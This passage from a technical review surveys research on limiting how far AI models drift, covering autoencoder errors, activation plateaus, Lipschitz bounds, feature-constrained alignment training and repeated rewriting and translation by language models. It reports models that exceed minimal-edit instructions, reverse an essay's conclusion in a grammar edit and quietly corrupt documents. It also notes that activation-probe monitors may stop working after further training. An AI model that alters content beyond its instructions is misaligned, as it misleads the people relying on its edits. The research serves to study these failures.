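which also weakens everything that x contained. At α = 0.3, the features of the original text have lost 30 percent of their strength. Lee and Heimersheim found that this loss accounts for much of the effect, and Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result. Their own baseline leaves x intact and adds a multiple of the difference between two other activations, y₁ − y₂.

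Most of the excess that Gurnee found disappears against this baseline. At layer 6, autoencoder errors and steps along y₁ − y₂ had nearly the same effect, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. Random steps with no preferred direction had a much weaker effect than either. The errors were therefore no more harmful than is usual for realistic changes. L2 distance alone is still a poor guide to how much a change affects the output, so testing an activation limit with random noise would make it seem safer than it is, as with pixel limits.

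Large distances can also be harmless. Some autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of minimizing L2 error. Their reconstructions are far from the original activations but cause little KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in the direction of these autoencoders' reconstruction errors, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50. For comparison, two unrelated activations are 82 apart on average. An L2 limit of 40 would rule out many of these changes.

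The errors of ordinary autoencoders are also largely systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the activation predicted between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in the size of the error, and between 15 and 72 percent of the error vector itself. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. A constraint that covers only what an autoencoder can reconstruct will therefore tend to miss the same kinds of information every time.

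### Plateaus and edges

The effect of a step also depends on where it starts. Heimersheim and Mendel took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence from the original output barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees. At that angle, the cosine similarity to the original activation was 0.77, and the activation had moved by 68 percent of its own length. When they started from artificial activations with a realistic mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately.

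They suggest that the network corrects errors. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must work despite some interference between them, and it could do this by suppressing weak signals. A random step adds a little to many features, perhaps too little for any one to register. Heimersheim also allows for a simpler explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

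In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found similar plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the last token's activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's and measured the change at the final layer. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply and leveled off again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. A 2025 follow-up, *Activation plateaus*, also describes long stretches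 of little change followed by a sudden shift.

Janiak and colleagues interpret the plateaus as regions of similar meaning, though their hand-picked examples mainly differ in what can come next. One of their "dissimilar" pairs differs only in whether a woman phones "her" or "him". The model predicts "mom" after "her" and a period after "him". The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

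Plateaus help a tight activation limit preserve the output, but edges make it hard to choose the limit. Suppose two activations are 80 apart and the edge between them lies halfway. A limit of 30 then preserves the output from either side. If another activation is only 20 from an edge, the same limit allows its output to change completely. A uniform limit has to be smaller than the distance from every activation to its nearest edge, just as a pixel limit has to be smaller than the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. The experiments followed random directions or straight lines to other activations, so a search for the nearest edge could find one much closer than those they measured.

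Edited activations may be less robust to small changes than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features. Even those that matched the statistics and geometry of real activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

### From activation distance to KL divergence

A guarantee has to cover the most sensitive direction, which is what a Lipschitz bound does. Let δ be a change to an activation and Δ the resulting change in the logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into next-token probabilities. If the rest of the network is K-Lipschitz, then

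‖Δ‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

The next step is from logits to KL divergence. Let p and p′ be the probabilities before and after the change, and u and u′ the logits. Since each log probability is a logit minus ln Σ exp(uᵢ),

KL(p‖p′) = ln Σ exp(u′ᵢ) − ln Σ exp(uᵢ) − Σ pᵢΔᵢ

The last term is the straight-line estimate of the difference between the first two. What remains is the error of that estimate, which is at most half the squared distance times the fastest rate at which the probabilities can change with the logits. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that this rate is never more than ½. It follows that

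KL ≤ ¼ · ‖Δ‖₂² ≤ ¼ · K² · ‖δ‖₂²

This holds for changes of any size and for both directions of the KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove a looser version, with ½ in place of ¼, in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*.

For rare outputs, a limit on the logits is more useful than the KL limit it implies. The difference between any two logits can change by at most √2 · ‖Δ‖₂, so the odds of any token can grow by at most a factor of exp(√2 · ‖Δ‖₂). This works like a ratio cap. The table shows what an activation limit of 0.1 guarantees for different values of K.

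| K | Largest logit change | Ceiling on KL divergence | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 nats | 1.3 in a million |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 nats | 4.1 in a million |
| 100 | 10 | 25 nats | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 nats | almost 100% |

The same activation limit thus gives a strong guarantee at K = 2 but no useful one at K = 1,000. In real language models, K is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The usual way to bound K is to bound each part of the network separately and multiply the bounds for consecutive parts, so the resulting bound can grow exponentially with depth. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unlimited.

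In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a provable Lipschitz bound K below 10 predicted 21 percent of next tokens correctly on web text, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. A constrained model matched the ordinary one only when K rose to 10²⁶⁴. With that K, guaranteeing a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats would require activation changes smaller than 2 · 10⁻²⁶⁵, far below what the usual number formats can represent.

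A small step can have a small effect even when K is enormous. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. A local bound, which holds only near a given activation, could be much tighter inside a plateau. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a local bound for attention and a training method that reduces it, but lists constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open research problem.

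### Alignment training with a limit on features

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to keep a model near its reference during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A KL penalty has to compare probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token, which for their Gemma models means about 262 million numbers in a text of 1,024 tokens. Their penalty instead compares the strengths of the most active autoencoder features:

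(1/k) · Σ (c̄ᵢ − c̄ᵢ⁰)²

where c̄ᵢ is the strength of feature i in the trained model, pooled over the tokens of an answer, c̄ᵢ⁰ is its strength in the reference model, and k sets how many features the sum covers.

To connect this penalty to behavior, they prove that the KL divergence at a token is at most ½ · M² times the squared difference in feature strengths there. The proof requires that the autoencoder reconstruct the activations of both models accurately, that the map from features to logits stretch no vector by more than a factor of M, and that the logits change only slightly. Nielsen and colleagues' theorem makes the third condition unnecessary, but the first is a serious limitation. If each reconstruction can be off by up to ε, the activations of the two models can differ by 2ε even when all their features are equal. If the final layer can stretch a vector by a factor of W, the logits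 can then differ by 2εW and the KL divergence can reach ε²W². With ε = 1 and W = 3, this is 9 nats of divergence that the penalty doesn't measure.

The penalty is also looser than the quantity in the theorem, because it compares feature strengths pooled across tokens rather than token by token. A feature that becomes stronger at one token and weaker by the same amount at another therefore adds nothing to the penalty.

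The method worked about as well as a token-by-token KL penalty and used about 17 percent less memory. GPT-4 Turbo chose the method's answers in 50.9 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 50.2 percent on one with 9 billion. Constraining more layers made learning harder. When the penalty covered three layers instead of one, the share of preference pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability fell from 64.1 to 51.4 percent.

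Yin and colleagues also applied the penalty only to features related to a particular behavior. The table compares training with and without it.

| Constrained features | Behavior measured | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Output in French | 80% | 3% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive answers | 65% | 5% |
| Safety | Successful attacks | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful content | Successful attacks | 30% | 5% |

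These effects are large, so a limit on activations can restrict behavior when it covers the directions that the behavior depends on, but the L2 penalty on all activations failed to prevent emergent misalignment. The constraint on French features was fairly selective, since German and Italian output fell less, to 45 and 50 percent. But holding the safety features in place made attacks succeed more often, presumably because it kept the model from learning to refuse.

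### Features that an autoencoder misses

A constraint on features can protect only the features that the autoencoder has found. Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 features on average, and some features were far more common than others, as in real models. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of directions and average number of active features.

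All four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per activation, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 percent, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. A good reconstruction can therefore occur with almost any rate of feature recovery.

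In the test with unequal frequencies, the autoencoders found almost only the most common features. If features are about equally strong when active, one that appears in 1 of every 100,000 activations accounts for about one two-millionth of the total squared length, so representing it barely reduces the training loss. An average limit on activation distance, like an average limit on KL divergence, does little to constrain rare changes, and a rare harmful behavior may depend on a rare feature.

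Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma and Llama models to compare trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random. These versions scored nearly as well on standard tests, including 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to a model's behavior, against 0.72 for full training. Good scores on these tests therefore can't establish that a constraint covers the right features, though the result doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless.

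### Similar outputs from different activations

A limit on output probabilities doesn't necessarily keep the activations close either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compute each logit as the dot product f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the last activation for text x and g(y) is a vector for token y. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves the output unchanged, so equal outputs can at best guarantee that activations match up to a linear transformation. Earlier work had shown that the activations of two models with exactly equal outputs do match in this sense, under a mild condition on the variety of the vectors.

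The 2025 paper proves that two models can have nearly equal outputs but very different activations. In its example, the first model's token vectors point in different directions from the center of a circle, and each activation lies near the vector of its most likely token. The second model rearranges the vectors around the circle and moves the activations with them. Each activation is still nearest to the same token's vector, so only the small probabilities of the other tokens change. As the vectors grow from length 3 to 18, those probabilities shrink and the KL divergence between the models' outputs falls from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The dissimilarity between their activations stays above 0.999, out of a maximum of 1.

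For example, suppose one model labels a picture "cat" with probability 0.999, "dog" with 0.0009 and "spaceship" with 0.0001, and another model swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0018 nats, but the logits are 3.1 apart. The first model treats cats as more like dogs than spaceships, and the second does the opposite.

Nielsen and colleagues' 2026 paper proves that a small logit distance guarantees similar activations, up to a linear transformation. If no probability is below τ, the squared logit distance is also at most 4 · (ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ = one in a million, that factor is about 760 million, so the bound allows a squared distance of 76,000 even when the divergence is only 0.0001 nats.

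The researchers tested the practical consequences on bird pictures. A teacher network learned to recognize 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest color. Student networks with the same design then learned to match only the teacher's probabilities for the kind of bird. The researchers checked whether a linear classifier could still read the attributes from each student's last activations.

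| Network | Correct kind of bird | Correct attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |

Guessing would get 3 percent of the attributes right, so the KL-trained student had lost nearly all the information about them that a linear classifier can use. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from more successful training.

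Neither paper tested language models of this kind, and both cover only the last layer. The students also learned their activations from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, which probably keeps the activations more similar. Still, some developers monitor a model with simple classifiers applied to its activations, for example to detect whether it represents a statement as true. A KL budget does not guarantee that such a classifier will keep working after further training, so developers would need to retest it.

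## Minimal edits and repeated rewriting of texts

Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter usually wants the text to stay close to the original. They can ask for grammar corrections only, or software can reject any new version whose sentence embedding is too far from the old one's. A single edit can satisfy either rule and still change the meaning, and when a model rewrites the same text many times, small permitted changes can add up.

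### Student essays under five instructions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares edits by models with edits by people. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku under five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The models worked both with and without the expert's comments. The table shows how far two of the models moved the essays in MiniLM's embedding space.

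| Instruction | Expert's comments | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | no | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Minimal edits | no | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Minimal edits | yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expansion | yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

With the expert's comments, Claude moved the essays by 0.225 when asked for minimal edits and by 0.199 when asked to expand them. Under the general instruction, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude least, but all three models moved them further than the students had. The models also moved nearly all the essays in the same direction, into a region where none of the students' essays lay, whereas the students' revisions went in varied directions.

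The large shifts for minimal edits are weak evidence that models ignore such requests. The prompt was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which limits its length but not how much of it changes. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared word frequencies before and after editing, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the expert's comments, Claude's general revisions averaged 0.48 and its "minimal" ones 0.57, so Claude changed the vocabulary more under the minimal-edit prompt.

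The grammar instruction is a better test. Measured with a second embedding model, from Google, the essays shifted by only 0.010 to 0.013 when the three models edited them without the comments. With the comments, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model following them could make changes that the instruction was meant to rule out.

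Even a grammar edit can reverse an argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would have to wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but they give examples rather than a count.

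In a separate trial, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among participants who chose to rely heavily on a model than among those who had no access to one.

### What sentence embeddings miss

A large shift between an essay's embeddings may reflect a change in style or vocabulary rather than meaning, and a small shift doesn't show that the meaning is the same. Negating a claim can leave its embedding almost unchanged, as in Cao's polar bear example, and reversing one sentence should change the embedding of a whole essay even less.

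Physical quantities allow a stricter test, because "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" mean exactly the same thing. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. In the two models they examined most closely, no pair of units gave equal quantities a similarity near 1 across the whole range of sizes. Both models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Opitz and Michail found that similarity depended strongly on spelling, which would explain this.

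Opitz and Michail also tested whether the cosine similarity between each model's vectors showed which of two quantities was closer to a third. Average accuracy was 68 percent and the best model reached 75, where guessing would score 50. Larger and newer models had no clear advantage. Cosine similarity gives every entry in the vectors the same weight, which might obscure the right information, so they fitted new weights to some of the measurements and tested them on others. Average accuracy on the held-out measurements rose only from 67 to 68 percent. If the same weakness carries over to whole sentences, a similarity threshold could accept a prescription in which 2.5 grams has become 7.5 and reject one that correctly converts the dose to milligrams.

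Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, tested whether cosine similarity can distinguish edits that make sense from edits that don't. They took 500 passages, averaging 46 words, and made two versions of each, replacing one to three words with synonyms in one and with random words in the other. In one passage, the synonym edit changed "good relations" to "right relations", and the random edit changed it to "than relations". When they represented each passage by the average of a language model's final activations, the similarity scores for the two kinds of edit had almost the same distribution. With one word replaced, the correlation between a passage's two scores was 0.94, so the score depended mostly on the passage and hardly on whether the new word made sense.

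The vectors in this test came from a GPT-style language model, and embeddings trained to compare sentences may do better. Qureshi and colleagues propose measuring the largest distance between corresponding words' vectors before the model takes context into account, then dividing it by the largest distance afterwards. This ratio separated synonyms from random words much more clearly. So far it works only for texts with the same number of tokens, which rules out most real edits.

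### How people judged texts that passed a threshold

Researchers who attack text classifiers have long relied on similarity thresholds. A typical attack replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier gives a different answer, and the threshold is meant to keep the meaning the same for human readers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether two leading attacks preserved the meaning of the texts they changed, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the researchers considered necessary. In one film review, an attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

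They then made one of the attacks stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, setting the minimum for whole texts at 0.98, and adding a grammar checker. The table shows the results for three collections of reviews.

| Reviews | Rating before | Rating after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
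| Businesses (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Films, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Stricter thresholds preserved meaning better on average. They also prevented most attacks, though some of the blocked replacements were probably harmless. The limit on words prevented more attacks than the limit on whole texts. On the single sentences, removing the word limit raised the attack success rate from 10.6 to 52.9 percent, while removing the text limit raised it only to 28.7 percent. The word vectors came from earlier work that had moved synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, a distinction that matters for preserving meaning.

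A high average rating does not bound the worst case. At the 0.98 threshold, on average only 5.6 of the 10 judges chose the most popular of the five answers. The negated grant-program sentence from the first section would also have reached this threshold in a different embedding model. Morris and colleagues warn that the question matters too, because people who are asked how similar two texts are tend to give high ratings to any pair that shares most of its words, even if the meanings differ.

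### One-word changes to a prompt

Sometimes a small change to a text should have a large effect. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six models on 50 programming problems after swapping important words in the descriptions, such as "max" for "min". A correct solution to the changed problem should normally fail the original problem's tests. Only 54 percent of the models' programs failed them, so almost half of the time the models had solved the original problem.

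The share of programs that adapted is probably lower than 54 percent, because a program can be wrong for both versions, and the models failed about 8 to 15 percent of the original problems even without edits. A familiar function name also made the old solution more likely. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the share of programs that still passed the original tests fell from 46 to 34 percent. The three models designed for reasoning did no better than the others.

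The researchers also replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms and measured how much the models' written explanations differed from those for the original prompts. Many differed by a cosine distance of 0.30 or more, but over half of these came with programs that still passed the original tests. This is the opposite of Claude's grammar edit, because the wording changed a lot and the behavior didn't.

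A developer might want a model to give similar answers to similar prompts, so that typing errors don't matter. But if a text distance defines which prompts are similar, this rule would also reward the model for ignoring a change from "max" to "min".

### How small steps add up

Like repeated training updates, repeated rewrites can add up. If each rewrite moves a text by at most d under some metric, n rewrites can move it by as much as nd, but comparing each version only with the previous one will never show a change larger than d. For example, a series of small edits could change "the drug cures most patients" to "helps most patients", then "helps many patients", then "helps some patients" and finally "may help some patients", which is a far weaker claim than the original.

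Cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity, can grow faster than this because, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, it isn't a true distance. For vectors scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance and the angle between them are both true distances. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction make 23 degrees, or a similarity of 0.92, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the cosine distance from 0.02 to 0.08. While the angles are small, n steps with a cosine distance of d can add up to about n²d.

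If each version of a text has a similarity of 0.98 with the one before, the angle between the first and last versions can reach 92 degrees after eight steps, which makes their similarity about zero. If the steps go in unrelated directions instead, the similarity is about 0.98⁸, or 0.85. The common direction in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's repeated edits could add up quickly at first. But if each edit makes the text more like what the model would have written anyway, later edits should change less.

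### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, the story was still mostly right after two rounds. By the tenth, it was about a bus that had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation, and by the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car that had collided with a rock.

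To measure the loss, another language model split each new English version into single claims and checked them against the original text. On news reports, the resulting factuality scores fell four to five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. This held for both a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. Translation through languages written in the Latin alphabet generally preserved more of the original content. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of the other languages in training.

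Longer chains lost information sooner. When each round went through both French and Thai, with one of the two models chosen at random for every step, about 6 percent of the claims were still correct after ten rounds and 4 percent after 100. With Chinese and German added, the share after ten rounds was about 5 percent. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts, although the models were instructed to preserve the full meaning, and the loss had not stopped by round 100.

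A stricter prompt and a lower temperature each slowed the loss in tests with the Llama model on 30 news reports. The prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, and the lower temperature made it pick the most probable token more often. Both are closeness constraints of a sort, though neither requires measuring a distance. However, the experiments used small models, and stronger ones would probably lose less in each round.

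### Documents edited by current models

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested much stronger models on work documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes, subtitles and crystal structures. Each task came with its reverse. For example, a model split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original content, so any difference after the round trip is an error. The table shows how much of the content survived, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

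| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Across all 19 models, about half of the content was lost after 20 edits. Scores after two edits were a poor predictor of final scores. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits but ended at 48 and 64, respectively.

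To compute these scores, Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that turns a document into a structured list of its contents and compares the lists, rather than comparing embeddings. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams in a recipe lowers the score a lot, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. They also tried general-purpose similarity measures, including a GPT 5.4 judge, but these explained at most a quarter of the variation in the scores.

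Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Losses of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, whereas the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice.

How much survived also depended on the document's length and field. After 20 edits by GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91 and those of about 10,000 scored 60. Most models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving the models tools to edit files and run code didn't help in the four cases tested. Scores have improved quickly, from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released in March 2026. Models released since then may well do better.

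### When drift levels off

Drift can stop because a text has reached a stable form. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always gives the same output for the same input, so if one round of translation returns exactly the text it started from, later rounds will too. This probably explains why, in Mohamed and colleagues' test with French, factuality at the lowest temperature fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling.

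Switching models can keep a text from reaching a stable form, because one model may change what another would have left alone. Saba and Skiena (2025), in *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*, translated 300 sentences through nine rounds and scored them with xCOMET, a learned translation metric. When one model did all the translating, the scores leveled off after an early decline. They fell fastest when three models took turns. Mohamed and colleagues found less consistent results. For French, mixing two models was worse than using either alone, but for Thai the mixture did better than one model and worse than the other.

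A curve can also flatten because almost no correct content remains to be lost. Mohamed and colleagues' longest chains all ended with about 4 percent of claims correct, whether they went through two intermediate languages or four.

In the document experiment, the loss slowed but didn't stop. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 percent of the content in the first round trip. If it had kept losing that share of what remained, 56 percent would have survived ten round trips, but 71.5 percent did. Similarly, 13.9 percent of runs lost at least 10 points at once in the first round trip. At that rate, 78 percent of runs would have had such a failure by the tenth, but only 55 percent did. The runs that hadn't yet failed probably involved easier documents or tasks, which would explain why the loss slowed. Even so, when Laban and colleagues extended the test, GPT 5.4's score fell from 73 after 20 edits to 59 after 100,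 although the same tasks kept repeating.

### What to compare a new version with

Comparing each version with the previous one is the simplest check, and it suits sudden failures like those in the document experiment if the measure can detect them. But if it misses an error, the damaged version becomes the reference for the next comparison, so later comparisons won't catch it. It also allows small changes to add up without limit.

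Comparing each version with the original text limits total drift. If every version must have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, the same limit applies after 100 rewrites as after one. However, the limit depends on the similarity measure, and a version that reverses the conclusion could still meet the threshold. The constraint would also eventually block an author making many small improvements, and it is of little use when an edit is supposed to change the document's form, such as splitting a ledger into several files.

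Checking each version against a list of facts it must preserve avoids some of these problems. For the student's essay, the list might include the judgment that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits. Claude's grammar edit would then fail the check even though it changed few words. For a recipe, the list would include the amount of butter but not the unit or the order of the ingredients. The list has to come from the original and stay fixed unless the author changes a fact. If software extracted a new list from each version, the list would include that version's errors.

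Mohamed and colleagues' factuality score measures whether the claims in the new text appear in the original, so a version that kept one correct claim and dropped the rest would score perfectly. Checking the new text for a list of required facts from the original catches omissions, but it misses false claims that a model has added. Catching both kinds of error requires checking in both directions.

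Comparing each rewrite with a fixed reference also gives a checker more than one chance to catch an error. If the checker detects an altered fact 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, an error that stays in the text has a one in 1,000 chance of going undetected in three successive checks. In practice, a checker that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, so the benefit is smaller. Using a different checker in some rounds should help.

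The main difficulty is writing the list. Laban and colleagues needed a separate program for each of their 52 fields, and they chose fields whose documents have a standard text format. An essay has no such format, and its meaning also depends on emphasis, tone and how confident the author sounds. A list could include the student's "perhaps" only if someone had noticed that the word mattered.
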